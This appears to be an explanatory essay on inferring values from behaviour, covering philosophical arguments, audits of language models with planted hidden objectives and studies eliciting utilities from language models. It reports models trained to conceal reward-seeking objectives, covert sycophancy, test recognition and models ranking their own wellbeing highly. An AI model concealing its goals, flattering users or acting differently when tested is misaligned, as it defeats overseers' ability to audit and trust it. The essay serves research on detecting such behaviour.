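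One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of conversations would be far too long. Block's argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle, though our intuitions about an object larger than the universe may not be reliable. Another critic agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but finds the fault in its conversation, because it only repeats lines that others prepared, like a suitor reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. This reply also relies on information outside the policy, which does not include where the lines came from. A committed behaviourist can accept that the machine is intelligent.

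### Finding a reward function in a program

Armstrong distinguishes knowing what a system does (its policy), knowing the algorithm that produces that policy, and knowing which parts of the algorithm are the system's beliefs, preferences and way of choosing actions. Many algorithms produce the same policy, and an observer who knows the algorithm can still label its parts in many ways.

His short rule for finding a reward function is to look for one component that scores histories and another that acts on the scores. The rule works on programs that have this structure. Suppose a robot buys lunch using one component that gives salad a score of 2 and cake a score of 1, and another that picks the dish with the higher score. From its purchases alone, an observer could equally well conclude that the robot prefers cake and always picks the worse dish. The program shows that the robot does not calculate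 its choice that way.

But suppose another robot assigns 1 to salad and 2 to cake, then picks the dish with the lower number. If the numbers are costs, the robot wants salad and gets it. If they are rewards, it wants cake, and a bug makes it choose salad every time. The observer can follow every step of the calculation without learning which description is right. The programmer's notes might help, but they would show what the programmer wanted, not necessarily what the robot wants.

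Armstrong would narrow the choice with structural assumptions about beliefs and preferences, such as that new observations change a system's beliefs quickly and its preferences slowly. Without such assumptions, one could label nearly the whole program "action selection" and treat the beliefs and preferences as parts that only pass information along, which is the indifferent decomposition again.

A critic thought that useful labels might be easier to find, because dividing a system into sensible parts makes it simpler to describe. For example, when hockey teams change ends, a description based on each team's desire to score needs only one change, while a list of the players' movements has to be rewritten. Armstrong replied that the division with the shortest description need not separate preferences from everything else. He thinks only experiments can show how often it does.

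Rice's theorem limits any search of this kind, because it shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose, for example, that a program does nothing until some other calculation finishes, and then acts on its reward component. A procedure that could always tell whether such a program will ever act on its rewards could also tell whether any given calculation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

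The theorem allows a procedure to succeed with many programs, especially those that people wrote to be readable. But a programmer can hide the reward calculation by scattering it across the code, or can work out the choices in advance and store them in a table. The robot would still buy the same lunches, but Armstrong's rule would find no reward function.

### Reward signals and values in the brain

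Nothing in a brain is labelled "values", and there may be no single component that holds them. Someone's preference for salad might be a complicated function of thousands of quantities in the brain, which observers calculate but the brain itself never does.

Reward signals show only part of what a person values, as *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) explains. People and animals learn to repeat what feels rewarding and to avoid pain and hunger, and evolution favoured reward signals that helped our ancestors leave descendants. But a person's concerns can reach well beyond those signals. For example, parents may want their children to flourish after the parents are dead, when no signal will reward them for it.

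Sotala suggests that the feelings attached to concepts record something like the value of a situation, meaning the rewards a person can expect from then on. On his account, a human value is a concept that groups together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that has come to feel good or bad in itself. Someone whose parents praised honesty may go on valuing it long after the praise stops.

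A machine could learn a person's values by mapping what rewards them, which concepts they have and how they feel about each concept. It would use this map to rank outcomes, and where the map was unclear, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find life in each outcome. It would judge its own plans the same way, so it would have to drop a plan to rewire the person's brain for more reward if that plan went against their values.

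Some evidence supports a link between feelings and value. In one study that Sotala cites, teenagers' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Feelings also change with bodily needs, as we would expect if feelings record value. Rats normally avoid intense salt, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state.

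Wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala mainly counts liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion than to something that matters to us. He calls this a preliminary conjecture based on intuition. It is also a normative assumption, since a scan can show that the two processes are separate but not which one we should serve.

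Sotala admits that his account is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an addict's wish not to want the drug. He also expects people to resolve conflicts between their values differently depending on which dilemmas they consider first. A machine that chose the order could influence the values it was supposed to discover.

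### Matching brains to decision algorithms

June Ku has proposed a more formal procedure, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The procedure looks for a decision algorithm, written in terms of beliefs and preferences, whose structure matches the causal processes in a person's brain. It favours algorithms that summarise the person's behaviour briefly and make the person out to be as reasonable as possible. It then covers many ways the person's thinking might develop, and gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions.

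Requiring the algorithm to match the brain's causal structure improves on fitting behaviour alone. If the customer's brain compares salad with cake before choosing, a planner that ignores all rewards has the wrong structure, even though it predicts the right lunches. But the preference for reasonable interpretations is Davidson's principle of charity, which may give the wrong answer when people do make mistakes. It could explain the customer's choices by changing tastes rather than temptation, only because changing tastes involve no error.

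One critic worried that people's moral views depend heavily on their social surroundings, and that some people might want to prevent further reflection from changing those views. Ku answered that the procedure follows correct reasoning from a person's deeper standards and leaves out distortions such as the pursuit of status. This helps only if the procedure can distinguish reasoning from distortion. To do so, it relies on the person's own standards, which may be confused or incomplete.

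Another critic pointed out that an observer who could predict every particle in a brain would not need to refer to beliefs or preferences to predict anything. The critic asked who was supposed to find the decision algorithm a better explanation, and suggested asking such an observer to model people by the standards they use to describe one another. People would again have to supply those standards.

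The same critic doubted that one could find a system's goals without looking at its surroundings. A metal strip that bends with temperature and closes a switch looks the same whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. But it keeps the room near a set temperature when attached to one and drives the temperature further away when attached to the other. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a system's thoughts are about the outside world if its reasoning is best understood as reasoning about what causes those states.

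### The pointers problem

Even a correct label on a brain component may be hard to use, a difficulty John Wentworth described in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, meaning that the person infers them from what they see and hear but never observes them directly. If Z stands for the latent variables, the person's utility is u(Z), and they choose the action with the highest expected utility under their own model.

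The person nevertheless wants Z itself to be good, and would not be satisfied with a high estimate of it. Suppose a donor wants the children in a distant village to be healthy, and judges their health from photographs. The donor thinks that half of the children are healthy, and that a healthy child smiles in 90% of photographs and a sick one in 30%. A smile therefore raises the donor's estimate that a child is healthy from 50% to

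(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

A machine that tried to maximise the donor's estimate of the children's health could pay the photographer to make every child smile. To improve their actual health, it has to work out which features of the real world the donor's variable "healthy" refers to. If the machine's own model describes bacteria, hormones and body weight, it has no variable called "healthy" and has to translate the donor's variable into its own.

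The translation may not exist, as in Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose someone leaves out food for their grandmother's ghost, and a perfect brain scan shows how much they care whether the ghost is content. If there are no ghosts, a helper could ignore this value, keep up the custom, or make sure the family remembers the grandmother. The scan may not show which of these to choose, because the person may never have considered the question. Some of Wentworth's readers think the right translation must depend on the person's preferences about how to revise their ideas.

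Wentworth describes a dilemma for the helper. If it uses the person's model of the world, it inherits the person's errors and may predict badly. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values. He is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree", which pick out a pattern that helps anyone make predictions, so even an alien would probably notice it.

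Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour gives little help here. Wentworth notes that people may care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices cannot show how much they care. A complete policy reveals somewhat more, because it includes what they would do if they could affect those strangers. But it still shows only how people respond to their own estimates, which may not correspond to anything real.

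### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can examine a language model's internals far more thoroughly than a brain's. They can also give a model an objective and see whether someone else can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game, in 2025. They gave a model false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score responses during training, such as the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. They also trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to conceal that it was doing so.

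*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Some of the evidence came from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active, though this was one of several techniques in the game. The result shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but not how much inspecting the model's internals contributed.

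What the auditors had to infer also matters. A model that adds chocolate to recipes may simply favour chocolate, or it may want high scores and believe that chocolate earns them. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method that can provide evidence on this by comparing models' output probabilities and listing the words whose probabilities differ most. For a model with planted beliefs of this kind, the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another planted belief. With Spanish text, it included colours, which matched a belief that the developers had held back for testing. A general wish for high scores explains this range of habits better than a fondness for chocolate does. However, this evidence is behavioural, because output probabilities are part of the policy.

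Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much each kind of access to a model helps an investigator find its hidden behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. A language model acting as investigator questioned each one and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful added tool made the target continue many varied pieces of raw text, without examining its internals, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

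Tools that used the target model's internals helped the investigator with some models and made it worse with others. They raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average. Success fell to 22.3% with a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make the target more honest, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they did not have.

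Internals were most useful when they suggested where to look. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation:

| What the investigator could use besides conversation | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 8 |
| A model that describes internal activity in words | 14 |
| Varied openings forced on the target's answers | 15 |
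| Varied raw text for the target to continue | 15 |

In one case, the autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. In another, the features related to programming problems, but the investigator failed to guess that the model was cheating on programming tests.

Other results depend strongly on how researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, and matched how often models with the same quirk showed it. A tool that answers questions about internal activity identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that learned it by imitating those models' answers. The strongest results generally required a comparison with a version of the model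 that lacked the quirk, and many real models have no such version.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more impressive result: when researchers planted objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But they ranked features by how much more active each was in conversations that showed the objective than in ordinary ones, so they had to know which conversations to compare, and an auditor with a new model does not know that. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that tools that help with planted behaviours may not help with those that arise naturally.

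Asking the model is no substitute for looking inside it. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary model with no planted objective gave false confessions in response to 4 of 22 questions, including a claim that it had a hidden objective.

These audits mostly test whether someone can find an unusual part of a policy that is too large to search. An investigator who already had the complete policy would know that a model opposes AI regulation, but would still need to ask why. The scoring does not test whether the investigator can answer that question, because a guess counts as right if it matches the behaviour the researchers planted. For example, one of the 14 behaviours is a secret wish for users to become attached to the model, and an investigator who reports that wish is scored as correct whether or not the model has any wishes.

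### What one still has to assume

A sufficiently good brain scan could provide evidence about the canteen customer that no record of lunches can. If it showed that the customer imagines enjoying the salad when ordering a day ahead, and does not think about other people's opinions, that would be strong evidence against reading the advance order as a flattering self-report. The scan might also distinguish the two people who value picnics differently in the rain, if their brains represent the chance of rain separately from the pleasure of a picnic.

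Conclusions drawn from scans rely on assumptions about what the scanned activity represents. Researchers would have to check these against cases where they already agree about what someone thinks. The conclusions also rely on the assumption that a correct account of someone's values must match the processes that produce the behaviour. Most people would accept this second assumption, which excludes many decompositions that fit the policy perfectly.

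Now suppose the scan shows that the sight of cake produces a strong craving, and that the customer enjoys cake no more than salad. An observer who counts only enjoyment, or only the plans the customer makes in advance, will call the craving a lapse, while one who thinks people are entitled to want different things at different times will call it a change of taste. These observers can agree about everything happening in the customer's brain and still disagree about which lunch to serve. Looking inside therefore reduces the normative assumptions an observer needs, but does not eliminate them.

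## What has been found by extracting preferences from language models?

Language models are the closest real case to Christiano's lookup table. A researcher can give a model any text, record the response, and start again from exactly the same state, because the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developer adds a memory. Researchers can therefore ask it the same question twenty times without boredom or an effort to sound consistent affecting the answers, as they would with a canteen customer. The model also calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, so for short answers researchers can sometimes read π(a | h) directly instead of estimating it from repeated trials.

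Researchers still can't collect the whole table, so they sample from it. Their results address three separate questions: whether a model's answers stay the same when the format changes, whether one utility function fits the answers, and whether that function predicts what the model does elsewhere. For example, a model that always preferred the outcome with the longer description would give stable answers that fit a utility function perfectly, but nobody would expect it to work harder when promised a long description.

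### From forced choices to utilities

Many studies follow a procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). In each prompt, researchers describe two outcomes, labelled A and B, ask the model which it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only "A" or "B". They present each pair in both orders, usually running each prompt ten times, and count how often the model picks each outcome.

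The number of queries needed to compare every pair grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared 144 scenarios, which form 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times. Five hundred outcomes would form 124,750 pairs, so larger studies ask about only some of them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used 12,500 comparisons to cover 500 items.

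The Thurstonian model turns these counts into utilities. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx², and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or 76%. A program searches for the means and variances that make the observed choices most likely.

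As with noisy rationality, the choices show only how large the gaps in value are relative to the noise. Large gaps are also hard to measure. With variances of 1, twenty identical answers would occur about a third of the time if the gap were 2.3 and 98% of the time if it were 4.4, so they barely distinguish the two. This is partly why it helps to compare outcomes close in value. Mazeika and colleagues' program starts with random pairs, then mostly compares outcomes that seem close and that it has rarely compared before.

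### Models that always pick the first option

Many language models favour a particular label or position. Suppose a language model answers "A" every time it has to choose between a car and $3,000. If the car is option A in ten trials and option B in another ten, the language model picks the car in half of the trials. The Thurstonian model then gives the car and the money the same utility, so the language model looks indifferent, although none of its answers was random.

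Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, answers "A" to express indifference when the prompt does not let it say so. When asked to choose between a sum of money and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both orders. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting, across a wide range of models.

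The same answers could come from a weak preference that a habit overrides. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by fitting a separate term for position. Suppose a preference for x adds 1 to the log odds of choosing it, and a habit adds 3 to the log odds of choosing whichever option comes first. The model picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. Averaging gives 55%, which suggests near indifference. With a separate term for the habit, the estimate is 73%, the rate at which the model would choose x if position had no effect.

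Both methods indicate that the model prefers x, but the estimated strength of the preference depends on what one assumes about the habit. This is a small example of dividing behaviour into values and mistakes.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, look in a model's output probabilities for habits such as favouring a position. If a model is indifferent and has no bias towards a position, each label should get a probability of one half. Two labels for the same option should also get equal probabilities. A further index measures how likely the model is to choose one of the options instead of replying with something else.

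### Utilities and exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues applied their procedure to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Larger models were more decisive, and their preferences formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately for larger models.

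More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The largest models' utilities were more alike than those of smaller models. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training data. They conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

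The results that drew the most attention were exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each X. They used these curves to calculate how many units of one good had the same utility as one unit of another. GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. The answers also implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

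An exchange rate depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of lives as well as to nationality. If two countries have the same slope a, an exchange rate of ten to one means that the utilities of equal numbers of lives differ by a × ln 10, or 2.3a. At that rate, with variances of 1, a model with a slope of 1 picks a life in Japan over a life in the United States 95% of the time, while a model with a slope of 0.1 does so 56% of the time. A rate of ten to one could therefore reflect a strong national preference, or a slight one in a model that hardly distinguishes one life from ten.

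Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models value delayed rewards and changes to their own preferences. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, though their main analysis excluded any model whose answers gave no consistent curve. Larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. They caution that this does not show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

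### Stability under changes of format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but changed the available answers. On a four-point scale without a neutral midpoint, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a midpoint labelled "No preference", it chose that option for every pair of the 11 countries. They conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to how researchers ask.

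The two teams agree about what GPT-4o does but disagree about which answers to count. "No preference" may be accurate, in which case the forced choices only break ties. Or the forced choices may reveal a preference that the model has learned not to express, just as the canteen customer may order salad in advance to make a good impression. Developers have good reason to train models to say that all lives are equally valuable, so this answer is weak evidence that nothing else influences a model's choices.

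If a model's preferences in forced choices only break ties, they should stop mattering as soon as one option saves more people, so exchange rates should be close to one. A rate of ten to one is evidence against this, provided the fitted curves are accurate. But a slight preference could also produce that rate if the model's choices depend little on the number of people saved.

Khan and colleagues also put 180 survey questions to five models, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. In another experiment, models compared cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values, such as individualism or long-term thinking. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three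 of six cultural dimensions. Giving them the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach also significantly changed the ratings on three dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues had reported the opposite for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, whose utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings, different option labels, typing errors and long passages of unrelated programming text. Both findings can be true, because a correlation depends on how much the outcomes differ in utility. If each format adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every utility, two formats would correlate at 0.94 across outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids, with utilities that have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation would be only 0.26 across similar outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A model may therefore rank disasters below gifts in any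 format, while its ranking of countries depends on the wording.

Newer models show similar rankings in the original format. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, nationalities, animal species and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Some of these comparisons may have been easy because many outcomes also differed in the number of lives saved. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes results of this kind, in which models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. These rankings are therefore not unique to one model, but the new results do not show whether they would persist if models could choose a neutral option.

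### Purchases and divisions of money

Economists test choices for consistency by checking whether some utility function could explain a set of purchases. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) summarise studies by Chen and colleagues (2023) and Ross and colleagues (2024) as finding that language models are substantially consistent in economic choices but sensitive to context. Mazeika and colleagues regard earlier such experiments as narrow because they often covered only a few decisions about dividing a budget.

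*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) shows that context can have a large effect on what models choose. When the prompt suggested pleasure rather than usefulness, every model in the study bought premium products more often, and the average model bought them more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36%. Context has similar effects on people's choices.

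A model could pass a consistency test within each framing and still choose differently when the framing changes. Whether those choices contradict each other depends on whether the observer counts a treat and a normal purchase as different goods, as with Sen's guest and the last apple.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on framing when models divided money between themselves and someone else. Most models favoured equal splits. The researchers used a standard formula for inequality aversion, in which someone who has more than the other person loses β units of utility for each unit of difference. Giving away a dollar costs a dollar and narrows the difference by two, so it is worthwhile whenever β is above 0.5. The models were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments, but when the researchers hid the social context, the models' choices moved towards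 maximising their own payoff. The models may prefer equality only when other people are clearly involved, or they may recognise a famous experiment and give the approved answer.

### Choosing tasks and then doing them

Most of these experiments involve hypothetical outcomes, such as GPT-4o being given a car. Wang and colleagues instead required 20 models from ten providers to carry out the tasks the models chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. They usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative tasks, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task had the same expected output length. The difference was larger in more capable models.

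In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of writing models produce when told to write whatever they like. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. All else being equal, such a question had about a 14% chance of being chosen over one at the reference level. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving bad news by not answering. The choices would also fit a different motive, reluctance to hurt the person asking.

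The researchers argue that training does not easily explain many of these preferences. Developers want models that will do tedious work, yet the models avoid it when they can. However, they could not compare the models with versions that had completed only the first stage of training, which teaches models to continue text that people wrote. People complain about tedious work in much of that text, so the models may be imitating them. The questions that models liked most were also written by a program rather than by users of a website, and models preferred well-written questions in general.

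Wang and colleagues also confirmed that more capable models contradict themselves less. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) was −0.67. It weakened only slightly, to −0.60, when they left out models with strong position biases. On a set of occupational tasks, leaving out those models weakened it to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. More capable models may seem more coherent on those tasks partly because they are less prone to picking the option in the same position.

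Having the model perform the task it chose makes the choice more than hypothetical, but it is not equivalent to paying people in an experiment. Economists pay their subjects because they are confident that people want money. A model that has to sort 160 words after choosing the longer list is worse off only if sorting words matters to it, and the experiment was partly meant to find out whether it does.

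Some developers publish preference tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic did so for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, covering five features of tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. A forum post that builds on the Claude 4 test, *do llms have stable preferences*, explains that Anthropic rated tasks with the Elo system used in chess and fixed the rating of opting out at 0. A positive rating means the model usually chose the task over opting out. Without this reference point, a ranking cannot show whether a model would rather do its least favourite task or nothing at all.

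### Do preferences predict behaviour elsewhere?

If fitted utilities describe something like goals, a model should try harder when success brings about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with four kinds of writing: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt told the model that its text was an entry in a competition, and that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models then judged which text was better without seeing what the prompt had promised. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

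| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse, that the judges could tell the difference, and that a promised consequence could affect quality. Highly ranked outcomes also did not improve the texts compared with offering no outcome. This comparison matters because even the lower-ranked outcomes often saved lives, which could have given a model good reason to do its best whichever outcome was offered. These results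 are good evidence that the rankings do not work as incentives, at least for writing tasks.

Preferences can still predict other behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute investigated whether models act on their preferences without being told to, and so whether they could pursue goals of their own, for example by deliberately doing a task badly. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but these had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks. Advice about donations closely resembles a choice between two charities, so it's unsurprising that preferences predict it better than they predict the quality of an essay.

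The measured gap between what models say and what they do also depends on where the question format allows neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. When models could answer neutrally in the abstract but had to choose in the scenarios, the two rankings of values agreed much better, because the neutral answers removed comparisons in which the model had only a weak view. When models could also be neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

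Another way to compare a model's words with its actions is to infer the priorities behind its decisions and ask the model to describe them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnoses in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* Given a description of a patient, the model output the probability of an illness and separately chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then estimated how much weight these choices gave to a missed illness relative to a false alarm.

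For instance, suppose a model never defers and diagnoses the illness whenever it reports a probability above 30%. At that threshold, the expected harm from each error is equal, so the model must treat a missed illness as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. But if it acts as though the probability is 50% when it reports 30%, it treats the two errors as equally bad. Reported probabilities are also responses to a prompt, so the study needs an assumption to separate beliefs from values, as every observer in the picnic example does. Yamin and colleagues checked that asking for probabilities in other ways did not change their results significantly.

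Researchers found that language models made fairly consistent decisions but described their own priorities poorly. The models also had difficulty adopting different priorities when the prompt specified them. A model's account of how it weighs errors is therefore unreliable, and the model may not comply when told to weigh them differently.

### Inferring preferences from games

Abels and colleagues applied a method related to inverse reinforcement learning to language models that play games with a partner. In these games, a player's actions depend on both its preferences and what it expects its partner to do. A model may cooperate because it values its partner's welfare, to get cooperation in return, or because it has misjudged its partner's intentions.

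In one game, players could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone. In another, they could contribute enough together to avoid a shared loss, and in a third, they could take from a common resource that might run out. The method estimates how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, it estimates how the model makes decisions: how steeply it discounts later results, how often it looks only one step ahead, how noisy its choices are, how often it repeats its last action, and how often it chooses without regard to value.

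Allowing for these imperfections improved predictions of choices that the researchers had held back. Models of behaviour fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and economic tasks, which measured the same four concerns, did not consistently help. For example, a language model might show concern for the environment when nothing else was at stake, but put its own payoff first when the two conflicted.

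These results suggest that researchers should measure preferences in situations similar to those they want to predict. A different list of possible mistakes might fit the same games equally well with different values, so the results don't show that the method has correctly separated the models' values from their mistakes. The three games are also more similar to each other than to a questionnaire, so similar habits of play may partly explain why results carried over.

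### One model, many characters

A language model can answer as almost anyone, whereas we usually assume that a person brings one set of values to every question. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to respond as various politicians and fitted utilities for each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. All these answers belong to one policy, because an instruction such as "You are Joe Biden" is part of the history to which the policy assigns a response.

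An observer who wants to know what the model prefers must therefore say which character they mean. Observers usually choose the helpful assistant that developers train models to play by default. This choice makes sense for predicting how the assistant will behave, but the table is not evidence that the assistant's preferences belong to the model any more than the simulated senator's do.

Characters can also mislead an observer who does not know they are there. Suppose a model answers each prompt as one of three characters, chosen at random, and each character has a consistent ranking of three options. The first ranks them x, y, z from best to worst, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Two of the three characters prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the combined answers form a cycle, with each of these preferences appearing two thirds of the time. A researcher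 who fitted a single utility function to the answers would conclude that the model was incoherent.

Models told to play a character do not always respond as that character would. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer surveys as if they were people from 15 countries. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as answers from different countries were from each other. With program-optimised prompts, they were still almost twice as far. Abels and colleagues had more success with 24 characters whose priorities they specified directly. The preferences they inferred from the games broadly matched the instructions, but deviated in ways that depended on the model, the game and the priority. A company that tells an agent to protect the environment on a customer's behalf should therefore check what the agent does when protecting it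 costs money.

### Recognising a test

A model may also respond differently when it recognises a test. Wang and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found recent models often recognise tests, and they accept that this could have affected their own results. They think the risk is smaller than in most evaluations, because their models had to do the work they chose and because most of the choices had no obviously right answer. The second reason is persuasive for a choice between writing crossword clues for 20 words or 40, but less so for a choice between a harmless question and a dangerous one, where any model trained for safety could guess which one the examiner hopes to see it choose.

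An observer with a model's complete policy would see its responses to both tests and ordinary use, even if the model could tell them apart. In practice, researchers can get closer to ordinary use by replaying real users' requests. A model given the same text, tools and starting state cannot tell the replay from the original. This is harder for a model that acts over many steps, because researchers must also reproduce how websites, files and other people would react to each action.

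Suppose a model says that all lives are equal when it recognises a test, but favours some nationalities when it thinks its choice will have real effects. A researcher who wants to predict harm should rely on the choices it made when it thought the effects were real. But those choices may not show what the model values. It may value equality but apply it carelessly when nothing in the prompt draws attention to the issue, or it may not value equality and claim to only when it recognises a test. These are the temptation and self-report readings from the canteen table, and even a perfectly disguised test wouldn't show which is right.

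## Can one use the system's own judgements instead of extracting its values?

In the canteen, the observer could let the customer decide whether their day-ahead orders or their counter choices show what they want. Simply asking them is no better than reading the order form, but their answer might be better if they had years to think, all the information they asked for and nobody to impress. An observer with a perfect model of the customer could work out what they would say under those conditions.

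Christiano turned this idea into a definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else instead of writing them down. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

### How the definition works

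Christiano's definition has three steps:

1. Record a person's inputs and outputs in detail, and find the simplest program that reproduces the record.
2. Put the modelled person in an imagined setting with ample time and computing power, where they can study, run experiments and think for centuries if they wish.
3. Define the goal as whatever the person finally outputs.

Nobody has to carry out these steps. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2¹⁰⁰)", which picks out an exact number that is very hard to compute. An AI system would act on its best estimate of the output. For example, it could be confident that almost anyone would reject human extinction after a century of thought, without simulating that century.

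Under this definition, the observer does not have to divide behaviour into values and mistakes, because the person's final output depends only on their policy and the setting. If the temptation and self-report readings both fit the complete policy, they imply the same output, so the observer does not have to choose between them. The person interprets their own behaviour, and may decide that some of their past choices were lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that every reward function fits every policy is therefore not an obstacle.

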